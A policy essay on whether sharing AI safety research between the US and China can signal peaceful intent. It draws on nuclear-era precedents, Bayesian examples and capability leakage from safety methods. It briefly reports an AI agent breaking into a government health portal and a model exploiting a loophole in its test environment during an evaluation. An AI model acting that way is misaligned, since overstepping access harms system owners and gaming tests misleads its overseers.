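The Soviet case offers the least evidence about whether sharing safety techniques shows peaceful intent. McNaughton's speech required almost no sacrifice from the United States, and Americans were safer if no Soviet officer could fire a nuclear weapon on his own authority. A government bent on dominance had as much reason to give the speech as a friendly one. The speech also came two months after the Cuban missile crisis, which would be a more obvious cause of any change in Soviet opinion that winter.

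Pakistan, which first tested nuclear weapons in 1998, was suspicious of American help in securing them. American officials feared that terrorists might obtain a Pakistani weapon, especially after the attacks of September 2001. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock would contain a hidden "kill switch" that let the United States disable their weapons. The worry was reasonable, because the American interest in keeping the weapons from terrorists was a reason both to provide an honest lock and to rig one.

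Suppose a Pakistani official was 40% confident that the United States was security-seeking, and thought that 30% of security-seeking governments would offer a nuclear weapon lock, while 45% of dominance-seeking ones would, because they could rig it. After the offer, his confidence would fall to about 31%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an offer can increase the receiver's distrust. McNaughton's speech carried no risk of a hidden switch, because Soviet engineers who wanted a lock had to build it themselves. Complex devices are harder to teach and harder for the receiver to check.

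(The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a more serious obstacle here than in the Chinese case, because Pakistan tested too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state.)

The Chinese evidence is richer, and most of it comes from Hecker. Chinese scientists knew that some of their American visitors came partly to gather intelligence. In June 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and several weapons institutes. Only two of them, John and Adele Hopkins, were full-fledged weapons scientists from Los Alamos. The other three had weapons credentials but worked on foreign intelligence analysis, and Hecker writes that the Chinese knew this. Agnew's hosts had let him take pieces of rock home from Lop Nur. Los Alamos wanted to analyse them because the type of ground affects how large a distant explosion looks on a seismograph.

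The Chinese still gave their American visitors what Hecker calls extraordinary access. This was not necessarily a sign of growing trust, because they had other good reasons to be open. They were learning too, and in 2004 Hu Side, the academy's former director, told Hecker candidly that cooperation would let China improve its basic science more cheaply. Showing Americans a working weapons programme may also have served as deterrence, although Hecker does not say that this was the motive.

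Other details suggest that trust remained limited. In February 1994 a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada Test Site, in return for the American visit to Lop Nur, and the Energy Department refused. In October, while Hecker was the academy's guest in Mianyang, the academy conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur without his knowledge. Hu wrote to Hecker of friendship, and over dinner a Chinese general praised the idea of collaboration, but such words are weak evidence because they are easy to offer.

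Some evidence does suggest that scientific contact can improve political relations between rivals. Hecker cites the historian Pete Millwood, who argues that exchanges between American and Chinese scientists from 1966 to 1978 helped bring about formal relations between the two governments in 1979. But both governments also wanted a partner against the Soviet Union in those years, so they had a strong reason to improve relations even without the scientists.

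The clearest record of how Chinese participants felt dates from after the Cox Report and shows that they were bitter. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons complex, wrote to General Qian Shaojun, then in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, offering to resume cooperation. Qian wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get his colleagues to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial, because the Cox Report had implied the opposite.

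Hu explained to Hecker why Qian would not give way. Chinese media had spread the American accusations, and much of the public came to believe that China's celebrated bomb designers had copied their work. Some of those scientists were hurt that even relatives and friends seemed to agree, and their government organised a gala to honour them. Contacts that might have built goodwill had instead publicly humiliated the people most involved. With his second condition, Qian wanted the Americans to acknowledge that the Chinese had also contributed to the exchange, not to provide more technology.

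The cooperation improved safety but not trust. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved the protection of 11 facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources elsewhere. But this work was mainly with civilian bodies, and Hecker does not know how much of it China's weapons complex adopted. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since stopped. In July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, held an unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts in Beijing. The nonprofit said that strategic competition had derailed official engagement (NTI 2026).

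Relations between scientists were much warmer in the Russian exchange. They had measured each other's nuclear explosions in a joint experiment before they discussed warhead safety, and from 1992 American laboratories also helped Russian ones secure their nuclear material during the chaos after the Soviet collapse. But this trust grew before the warhead exchange and made it possible. The governments were also on better terms, or they would not have allowed the joint experiment. The Russian case is therefore good evidence that trust leads to sharing, but much weaker evidence of the reverse.

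The Kremlin did not come to share the scientists' confidence, at least not for long. In February 2007, the year the exchange ended, President Vladimir Putin told a security conference in Munich that the United States had overstepped its national borders in every way. By then the two countries had quarrelled over the enlargement of NATO, the war in Iraq and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Perhaps relations would have been worse without the exchange. But thirteen years of technical cooperation did not outweigh those disputes, and none of Ding's other receivers is a better example of a government changing its view of American aims because of a safety technique.

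The Russian case supports RAND's advice to start expert contacts early. So does the failure with China, where Washington cut off the contacts through which experts might have shared the technique.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

The boldest American offer was to share a technology that did not yet exist. In 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting down ballistic missiles, partly from space. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and use the shield to stop whatever missiles the Soviet Union had left. In response, Reagan offered to share the technology around the time of his 1985 Geneva summit with Mikhail Gorbachev, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum. Reagan repeated the offer when they met at Reykjavik in October 1986.

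The American notes of their second session, published in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, show Reagan offering a treaty that would commit the United States to sharing the benefits of missile defence as both sides got rid of their ballistic missiles. He said he wanted everyone to have the defence and would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits.

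Gorbachev replied that he could not take Reagan seriously. He said the United States would not give the Soviets oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", and that sharing its advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution", which he did not expect. He also said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

The next morning Reagan offered a binding treaty to share the research. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he said the United States would do so out of self-interest, since a technology that everyone had would threaten no one. This is a good reason to share if a government wants stability, but one that hoped to dominate the Soviet Union would have the opposite interest. Gorbachev had to consider that possibility, and Reagan's argument was convincing only to someone who already accepted his account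 of American aims.

Reagan seems to have been sincere, but his offer had several weaknesses. He was promising to share a shield that scientists had not yet built, so he would give up nothing until it existed. A president who meant to keep the shield for the United States alone would have promised the same. The temptation to break the promise would also be greatest once the shield worked, because the Soviets would then be least able to punish the United States for refusing to share it. Eliminating ballistic missiles would have made the shield less dangerous, but research would continue for years while both countries still had missiles.

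Gorbachev also judged the promise by what the United States was already doing. It was restricting sales of far less sensitive goods, even dairy equipment, and he gave those restrictions more weight than the promise. A country that intended to give away its most advanced military technology would presumably have been willing to sell such goods. A Chinese official could apply the same test to an offer of AI safety techniques from a government that is tightening its controls on chips.

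The Soviets did not much want American missile defence technology, either. Gorbachev said that they would not build a missile defence of their own and would answer an American one by other, cheaper means. Reagan suggested that both sides go ahead, and that the Soviets share their solution if it turned out better. Gorbachev replied that it would not be better, only different. In the Chinese and Russian cases, by contrast, the recipients had a use for what the Americans knew.

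Reagan had a little over two years left in office, which also weakened the promise. In the second morning's talk, Gorbachev said that he might not be able to make the same proposals in a year or so, and Reagan answered that they were both in the same situation. Even a Soviet leader who trusted Reagan completely had to consider what later presidents would do with the shield. The United States did leave the ABM Treaty in 2002, under a later president.

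Reagan appealed to history too. He said that after World War II the United States had been the only country with nuclear weapons and could have dictated to the whole world, but had instead offered to put them under international control. Gorbachev said he would like to move on to his next question. Neither man mentioned the locks McNaughton had described to the Soviets 24 years earlier. If that gesture had left any lasting goodwill, this would have been the natural place to bring it up.

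Gorbachev wanted each country to be sure that the other was not acting behind its back while they cut their arsenals. He proposed that for ten years neither side would withdraw from the ABM Treaty and that SDI research would stay in the laboratory. Accepting would have been a credible signal of peaceful intent from the United States, because it would have immediately limited what the country could do. A president who planned to attack from behind a shield would have given up more than one who wanted only safety, because he would have lost years of testing he needed.

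Reagan refused to confine the research. He told Gorbachev he had pledged to the American people that SDI would contribute to peace, and he could not go back on that pledge. He also wanted protection against a future madman with nuclear missiles, such as the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. A president with no aggressive intentions could have had the same reasons, so his refusal did not prove hostility, but it left Gorbachev with only the promise to rely on.

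In the final session, the Americans made a partial concession. According to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan offered to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years while continuing the research, development and testing it permitted. Gorbachev still insisted that testing be confined to the laboratory. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media notes that the two leaders had come close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks broke down over where the Americans could test the missile shield they had promised to share.

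## Whether sharing AI safety research costs enough to persuade

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev did not believe that the United States would ever hand over its missile defence. A government that really did hand over AI safety research would not face that doubt, but its rival would still have to ask whether a state seeking dominance would have done the same. Anyone who thinks the gift shows peaceful intent relies on four premises:

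1. A dominance-seeking state would not share the research.
2. The receiver can see what the sharing cost.
3. The receiver credits the state, although private companies do most of the research.
4. The state's other acts do not outweigh the gift.

If any one of these is false, the gift is weak evidence of peaceful intent, even if the other three are true.

### Whether a dominance-seeking state would share too

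In many cases, even a hostile state would share research on keeping AI systems under human control, out of the same self-interest that would lead it to share a pathogen test. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies today's neural networks, points out that Washington and Moscow cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country now wants AI to take over. Chinese state television broadcast his remarks in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). His argument gives rivals a good reason to cooperate, but it applies to every kind of government, so a rival that sees Washington cooperate for this reason learns little about whether Washington's intentions are peaceful.

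Some supporters of cooperation stress that it requires no sacrifice. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe arguing in China before the May 2026 summit that common cause on AI's shared risks "is not a concession". Brundage and Werner expect the United States to benefit. They think sharing safety lessons could make American products more attractive abroad, and repairing open-source software could make allies more likely to support American AI leadership over China's. A government seeking dominance would also want both benefits, so pursuing them would not by itself show peaceful intent.

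A government gives up even less by sharing research that is already public. American developers published the basic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback years ago, so a government would give up nothing by sending Beijing the papers.

A dominance-seeking state would withhold some safety research. For example, a method for controlling very powerful models might let Chinese developers use systems they would otherwise lock away. The United States would then lose part of its lead, which would hurt it most if it had planned to use that lead against China. Sharing such research can therefore meet the separating condition, since it hurts a dominance-seeker more than a security-seeker, but it is convincing only because it strengthens the rival.

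### When the price is lost advantage

Sheehan offers a test for what to share. He writes that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. By this test, the best techniques to share are ones that any American government would share.

Suppose, for illustration, that each percentage point of added safety in Chinese models is worth 1 to the United States, whatever its aims, and that being trusted is worth 10. Each percentage point of added Chinese capability sets a security-seeking United States back by 1 and a dominance-seeking one back by 3, because the dominance-seeker means to use its lead. Sharing Sheehan's technique, which adds 25 points of safety and 2 of capability, then leaves the security-seeker better off by 33 (25 + 10 − 2) and the dominance-seeker by 29 (25 + 10 − 6). Both would share it, so sharing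 would teach Beijing nothing about American aims.

Now let a technique add *s* points of safety and *c* points of capability. The security-seeker will share it if *c* is less than *s* + 10, and the dominance-seeker will refuse if 3*c* is more than *s* + 10. Only techniques in between tell the two apart:

$$\frac{s + 10}{3} < c < s + 10$$

A dominance-seeker would share a technique that makes Chinese models 25% safer unless it also made them at least 12% more capable, about six times the leakage in Sheehan's example. If a gift had no safety value, such as a shipment of chips, a capability gain of just over 3% would be enough to distinguish a dominance-seeker from a state with peaceful intent. The safety benefit makes sharing less convincing because it gives a dominance-seeker a reason to share too.

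A dominance-seeker might care less about Chinese accidents, for example because it expected to win before one happened. If it did not care about them at all, it would refuse any technique that added more than about 3% to Chinese capability, but it would still share Sheehan's.

The central difficulty with using safety research as a signal is that a state may have to give up some of its advantage to be convincing. Research that doesn't help a rival build more capable AI would then be weak evidence of good intent, while research that helps enough to be convincing may be too dangerous to share.

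Writers in both the US and China propose limits on sharing that tend to rule out the most convincing material. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, includes sharing AI research among its aims. According to Zheng Youde's summary of the plan in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026), the two countries would share alignment and control research only where the gain in safety clearly exceeds the risk of spreading capability. Zheng would keep model weights, trade secrets and sensitive training data out of any cooperation.

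Liu Chong, who directs a centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, takes a similar position. Choi Heon-gyu's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* draws on the *South China Morning Post* to report the proposals Liu made just after the September 2026 summit. Liu says that the two countries need not share core technology or model parameters. He wants them to agree instead on how much autonomy in an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training, among other terms. These limits make sense if the aim is safety, but they also mean that a state could meet Liu's request in full without giving up anything that a state seeking dominance would want to keep.

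### Whether the receiver can see the cost

Chinese officials would see the research, but they would not know what the United States gave up by sharing it. They would not know whether American laboratories had previously kept a shared technique secret or still used it, or how many better techniques the laboratories were holding back.

The expensive gift should raise Chinese leaders' trust from 40% to 87% if they can tell it from the cheap one. Suppose they can't, and think each equally likely. Averaging the earlier rates, they would expect 65% of security-seekers and 32.5% of dominance-seekers to make the gift they see. Their trust would then rise only to 57%, even though the Americans gave the expensive gift.

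Chinese engineers could find out what the technique was worth by using it. If it made their models markedly better, they would know that the Americans had given something up, because China would now have the capability.

If American companies were more open, it would be easier to judge how much they give up by sharing safety research. If a laboratory had already published which tests it ran on its own models and what it found, Chinese experts could check whether the tests it shared were the ones it relied on. Liu asks for something similar, saying that many of the most advanced American models are closed, which adds to other countries' worries, and that American companies should take the lead in disclosing information about risks. Such disclosure would not show peaceful intent by itself, but it would make any research they share later easier to interpret.

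### Who gets the credit

In September 2026 Calif, a small California security company, published a way to take full control of an account on WeChat, the Chinese app that more than a billion people use to talk, pay and do business. The attack took seconds, and the victim saw only an incoming call from a contact. Calif reported the flaw to WeChat's owner, Tencent, whose engineers quickly fixed it, according to Thorbecke in *AI armageddon looks different from China*.

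This disclosure would have been good evidence of peaceful intent if the American government had made it. A government that planned to spy on Chinese citizens or stir up unrest would have given up an excellent way to do so, while one with no such plans would have lost little. But a private company made the disclosure, and security companies gain customers by finding flaws in famous products. At most, Beijing could conclude that Washington had not stopped the company.

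Governments sometimes treat a rival's companies as part of its state. Chinese military researchers saw DeepMind's work on AlphaGo that way. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, did the same to China when they accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the agencies thought the campaigns probably had "Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the accusation groundless. Both examples concern threats, though, and governments may not also give a rival state credit when its companies are generous.

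Washington could earn credit for sharing research by making the decision itself. In June 2026 the United States briefly suspended foreigners' use of two models made by the American company Anthropic and restored access some weeks later, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*. This showed that the government can control what American companies offer abroad, so Chinese officials may reasonably treat what it permits as partly its own choice. Still, American officials may permit a transfer because a company lobbied for it or because nobody objected. If Washington paid for the research or sent its own scientists to explain it, Beijing would have less reason to doubt that the gesture was Washington's.

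Companies hold most of the research but are largely missing from the official talks. A Treasury secretary who promises to share testing methods is therefore promising something the government mostly doesn't own. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who studies AI governance, told Lim and Kok that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage whatever the governments agreed.

### Conflicting American signals

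In 2026 American officials talked about exchanging safety practices with China while doing many things that Chinese leaders could interpret as hostile. Early in the year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy memorandum to make American forces "AI-first". The distillation accusations came in September, two weeks before Xi's state visit. The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls in November, six days after Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected to exchange testing practices.

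Trump has sent mixed signals. He has made clear that he does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But on 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that the Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail.

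The most awkward case for supporters of reassurance is a sincere American safety proposal. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow the development of the most advanced models when safeguards fall behind. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes him as wanting the United States and its partners to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", because a lead would give them room to slow down. His essay also called for blocking chip sales to China, restricting distillation and preventing the theft of model weights.

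Amodei combines these because he thinks a company or country that is only just ahead cannot pause without being overtaken, so a larger lead makes caution possible. But that lead is a danger to Beijing. Even a Chinese leader who accepted everything Amodei wrote about risk would be looking at a plan that works better the further China falls behind. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Beijing is likely to weigh both the safety benefits and the competitive consequences of such a proposal.

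### How Chinese officials and scholars read American proposals

The Chinese foreign ministry replied to Amodei on 14 September that spreading "narratives of threat" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Zhao points out that the spokesman objected to the framing but took no position on slowing development. But Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government sees slowing down as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, cites an op-ed in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

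The suspicion extends to American companies and to how AI risk is defined. Zheng finds it odd that American companies warn of losing control of AI while racing to build more capable models. He does not think this proves that they are spreading panic on purpose, but says they may be using safety to strengthen their competitive position. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Tsinghua University researcher Dong Ting argues that countries and companies now compete internationally to define AI risk, promoting accounts that suit their interests. Dong does not conclude that cooperation is hopeless, and describes the competition as part of how countries learn to deal with an uncertain technology.

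Chinese scholars are much more open to exchanges about testing than to calls to slow down. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) supports joint discussion of evaluation and safety testing, and asks Washington not to see every aspect of AI governance in terms of containment. Li Yan, Liu's colleague at the same think tank, thinks China could learn from American experience in deploying advanced models safely, and the United States from Chinese rules on algorithms, synthetic media and AI agents. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li also asks both sides not to turn safety standards into weapons, and says healthy competition should not mean cutting off the other's supply chain.

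Li writes that sitting down to talk would itself be a major positive sign, whatever the two countries discussed. If Chinese leaders agreed, Washington could get some credit just for attending. But Li thinks the American attitude has changed because Washington increasingly realises it cannot manage the dangers alone. That is a self-interested reason, and it would also motivate a government seeking dominance.

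Most of this evidence comes from spokesmen, state media and scholars at institutions close to the state, some of them writing for foreign readers, so the leadership's private view may differ. No published account describes an actual gift of a safety technique, so there is no published Chinese reaction to one. Because the charge of containment is about calls to slow down and limits on chips, Chinese officials might be less suspicious of a useful safety test.

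A rival state would still receive shared safety research alongside other news about the country sharing it. CCTV's programme on the September summit praised the new channel for reporting AI incidents, then turned to an American military race, covering Hegseth's memorandum and a CNN report that American forces had nearly boarded a merchant ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo as nuclear material.

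Bayes' rule can show when news of tighter chip controls outweighs a gift of safety research. Suppose that in a given year 60% of security-seeking governments would tighten controls, out of fear of Chinese models, and 90% of dominance-seeking governments would. If a gift that sacrifices little has raised China's confidence that the government is security-seeking from 40% to 47%, the new controls lower it to 37%, below where it started. If a gift that sacrifices a lot has raised it to 87%, the same controls lower it only to about 82%.

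So conflicting acts do not cancel every gesture, but they can easily cancel the kind that sharing safety research is likely to be. This calculation also leaves out that people seem to give hostile acts more weight than friendly ones.

### Costs that pass on no capability

A state that does not want to give up an advantage could try to show peaceful intent by admitting embarrassing failures instead. When OpenAI apologised on 28 September for an AI agent that had broken into an Australian government health portal, it suffered embarrassment but gave away no technique. If American officials told Beijing about accidents like this, they would ease the fear that American laboratories are reckless. They would do less to ease the fear that the United States seeks dominance, because a government that seeks dominance can also admit accidents, especially ones the victim has already discovered.

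An admission about military AI would be more informative. The public learned about the merchant ship from CNN. If the Pentagon itself had told Beijing, it would have revealed a weakness in systems that a government hoping to intimidate China would want to look strong.

Opening laboratories or data centres to inspection would be better evidence of peaceful intent than sharing safety research, because inspection would do little harm to a state with nothing to hide and a great deal to one concealing an offensive programme. But inspection can also leak technical knowledge. Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside laboratories with the same access as employees, and a Chinese evaluator with that access could learn how to build the model. Counting chips from outside would leak far less, but it would show how much computing power the Americans had and very little about what they meant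 to do with it.

Reciprocity is another obstacle. Kimmel doubts that China will offer the transparency that arms control usually needs, because it is still trying to catch up in AI, as it is in nuclear weapons. The United States could open itself to inspection without asking for the same in return, which would be a stronger signal than a mutual arrangement but much harder to defend in Congress.

Criticism at home is a cost that Beijing can easily observe. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States "will lose the race to China" if it rushes AI regulation into law, and Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who gave China safety techniques in that climate would face loud public criticism, which Chinese officials could follow in the newspapers.

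How much Beijing should infer from domestic criticism of a president who shares safety research depends on whether a president seeking dominance would suffer more from it than one seeking peace. He probably would if his supporters also wanted dominance, unless he could privately assure them that sharing the research was a trick. A president could also soften the criticism by arguing, as Kelly and Beall do, that cooperation is not a concession. But Beijing would hear that argument too, so the better it worked in Congress, the less sharing the research would prove. Criticism can also end the exchange, as it did after the Cox Report.

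Finally, a government could give up security holes that it might have used in an attack. This would not teach its rival to build better AI, and a government planning attacks would lose the most. The idea is also unusually practical. Kimmel asked former American officials who had negotiated with China, and experts in unofficial AI dialogues, to rate twelve topics for government talks. The former negotiators gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close holes in open-source software.

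The most informative of these sacrifices are accepting inspection and giving up security holes, neither of which is a way of sharing safety research. A state seeking dominance would lose more by making them than a peaceful state would.

### Confidence without trust

Sheehan avoids most of these problems by expecting less from the exchange. In what he calls "AI safety in parallel", the United States and China each make AI safer because they believe their own national security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks help them do it better and let each see what precautions the other is taking. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and calls trust between the two countries "both unrealistic and unnecessary".

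He wants the talks to give each side confidence that the other understands the technology, its risks and how to reduce them. If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, the Americans need not believe them. They can ask how the Chinese tests work, what went wrong with earlier versions, and why the testers set a threshold where they did. People who haven't done the work will struggle to answer questions that are easy for those who have.

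Good answers are a costly signal, since they are easy to give for a laboratory that has done the work and very hard to fake for one that has not. But they signal competence, not peaceful intent. That signal does not depend on any of the four premises, so it works whether or not a dominance-seeking state would take part, and whether Beijing credits Washington or its companies. A new export control gives Beijing no reason to think that American laboratories have stopped testing for pathogens.

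Sheehan suggests combining what officials learn in the talks with a hard look at the other side's interests, and does not claim that understanding guarantees action. A government that understands a danger and would suffer from it will probably do something about it, with or without goodwill toward its rival.

Some Chinese experts hold similar views. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the proposed system for reporting AI incidents requires the two countries only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Xiao, writing in *Foreign Policy*, hopes that dialogue will build technical confidence but does not expect it to end strategic competition. Liu is more ambitious and hopes that a common understanding of risk will gradually build trust.

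Such exchanges can also last. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on AI terms, according to the Tsinghua centre's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). The centre says the talks improved understanding on key issues, but it is not a neutral judge because it co-hosts them.

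What each side learns may not reassure it. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks that worry American companies, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to experience them. Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, calls this an unhelpful turn in the debate. An American who heard Xu's view in a technical meeting would learn something useful about how Chinese industry thinks, but would probably leave more worried.

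Competence can also make a rival more frightening. The Chinese leaders in the earlier example saw a 15% chance of American domination, partly because they gave the United States only a 50% chance of being first to a decisive advantage. If excellent technical meetings convince them that American laboratories can control very powerful systems, they might raise that chance to 60%. The chance of domination would then be 18%, although nobody has behaved badly. On the other hand, they may be less afraid that Americans will cause a disaster, and less tempted to cut corners in response. Sheehan's proposal addresses the fear of recklessness well, but it leaves the fear of dominance unchanged or slightly worse, and he does not claim otherwise. He also concedes that his modest goals may prove insufficient.

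### Asking the same of China

China also shares a good deal of AI safety work, and Washington has to judge whether this shows peaceful intent. In September 2026 a Chinese standards committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in Chinese and English, which covers models that deceive evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves. The framework helps American experts understand Chinese thinking, but a China seeking dominance would also have had no reason to keep it secret. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Xi's warnings about losing control of AI, along with similar Chinese statements going back to 2017. A China seeking dominance could easily issue such warnings too, though repeating them for years may make them somewhat more credible.

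In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Because the journal mainly addresses Party members, the article is harder to dismiss as a performance for foreigners. But it does not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as only the journal's own view. It is also evidence of what the Party understands, not of whether it wants to dominate anyone.

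China's most valuable contribution is open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Unlike a safety test, an open-weight model gives its recipients real capability. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Zhou Bo of Tsinghua describes open-source AI as part of China's international cooperation, which mostly serves developing countries but is also open to developed ones.

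Yet a China that wanted dominance would have good reason to release open-weight models. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a Chinese political economist, urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. He compares the plan to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside. If countries build their economies on Chinese models, China gains influence over them. Giving away capability therefore proves good intent only if it would hurt a state seeking dominance more than it would help.

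Washington can see which weights a Chinese company has released, but not what the company or the government has kept back. It is also hard to credit Beijing for these releases, because the companies have commercial reasons to make them. Anyone who believes the distillation accusations will think Chinese companies are giving away capability they copied from American ones. Kimmel lists the spread of open-weight models among the dangers that American critics of Beijing complain about. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can hardly control it or take it back, so its safeguards depend on whoever runs it.

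Open weights make Chinese models easier for foreigners to examine. Frontier Security, an American firm, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in the test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. Most leading American companies keep their weights closed, so Chinese researchers cannot examine their models in the same way. This gives some force to Liu's demand that American companies disclose their risks first. But Chinese companies choose which models to release, and a government seeking dominance would keep its most threatening systems secret.

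## How shared safety techniques can make a rival's AI more capable

Sharing safety research is most convincing as a sign of peaceful intent when it strengthens the rival, so a government considering it needs to know how much it would strengthen the rival. Capability leakage is a gain in the receiver's AI capability that comes from research shared for safety. For example, Chinese developers might use an American safety technique to build models that solve harder problems, or to do the same work with fewer chips.

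Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish research that advances the best AI anywhere from research that helps a rival catch up. Suppose American models score 100 on some scale and Chinese models score 90. If scientists from both countries jointly invent a technique that adds 2 points to everyone's models, the scores become 102 and 92, and the American lead is still 10. If American laboratories already use the technique and Washington passes it to Beijing, only the Chinese score rises, to 92, and the lead shrinks to 8. A government that fears losing its lead has more reason to worry about the transfer, while people who fear powerful AI in anyone's hands have more reason to worry about the joint invention, because it raises the top score.

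Most proposals for sharing concern techniques that American laboratories already have, so any leakage would mostly narrow the gap.

### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer uses people's ratings to train a second model to predict which answers they prefer, then adjusts the original model until the second model scores its answers highly. Raters mark down rude or dangerous answers, but also wrong, vague or irrelevant ones, so the training makes a model both better behaved and more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The training had made the small model better at doing what people asked, without teaching it more facts.

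RAND calls the method directly dual-use because it works for any set of values. Raters can reward answers that respect freedom and equality, or ones that follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. A government that shared a better version of the method would help its rival make models that obey the rival.

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has already used American safety research to improve one of its models. Its December 2024 report on the V3 model credits constitutional AI, a method that the American company Anthropic published in 2022 to make models harmless with less human labelling. The developer writes down principles, and a model judges answers against them. DeepSeek had V3 itself judge answers, and reported that this considerably improved V3's results in tests where the quality of an answer is a matter of judgement. Anthropic had published the method openly, so this was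 not a case of the US government sharing research with China.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

A good test for a dangerous ability has a set of tasks and a reliable way to score the results. A developer needs the same two things to train that ability into a model, because the developer has the model attempt the tasks many times and reinforces whatever scored well. RAND gives the example of a test that measures how much a model can help with cyberattacks.

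The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built tests that would suit this purpose. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A developer who had the simulation could reward a model for each step it completed, and the model would learn much more easily from these rewards than from a single one at the end.

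A rival could also benefit without training on the tasks. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a numerical score gives a developer a target, because it shows which version of a model has come closest to the ability being tested. They are more concerned about elicitation techniques, the methods evaluators use to get a model's best performance so that they can find out the worst it could do. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their reasoning models. Sharing a new technique of this kind would immediately improve the rival's models.

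RAND's example of the cyberattack test is hypothetical, but GPQA is a documented case of a milder effect. This set of very difficult science questions was intended to support experiments on how human experts can get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than they do. It has since become a standard measure of how capable a model is. *ReSI* (2026), for example, used it to check that a safety-training method had not made models less capable. Developers everywhere can also use it to measure their progress in building stronger models.

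(A test can also reveal secrets about the state that wrote it, which is a separate danger.)

### Research on how models work

Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings, partly so that developers can check whether it is safe to use. RAND says that in a few cases their discoveries have inspired changes to the basic design of AI systems that made the systems more efficient but no safer. It does not name the cases.

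The Mamba architecture is a plausible example of safety research helping to make AI more capable. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Mamba's designers wanted an alternative to the transformer, the standard design, because the computation it needs rises steeply as texts get longer. They used a task based on induction heads as an early test of whether their design could do what transformers do. Interpretability research identified an ability that a more efficient model needed to keep, though it did not give them the design itself.

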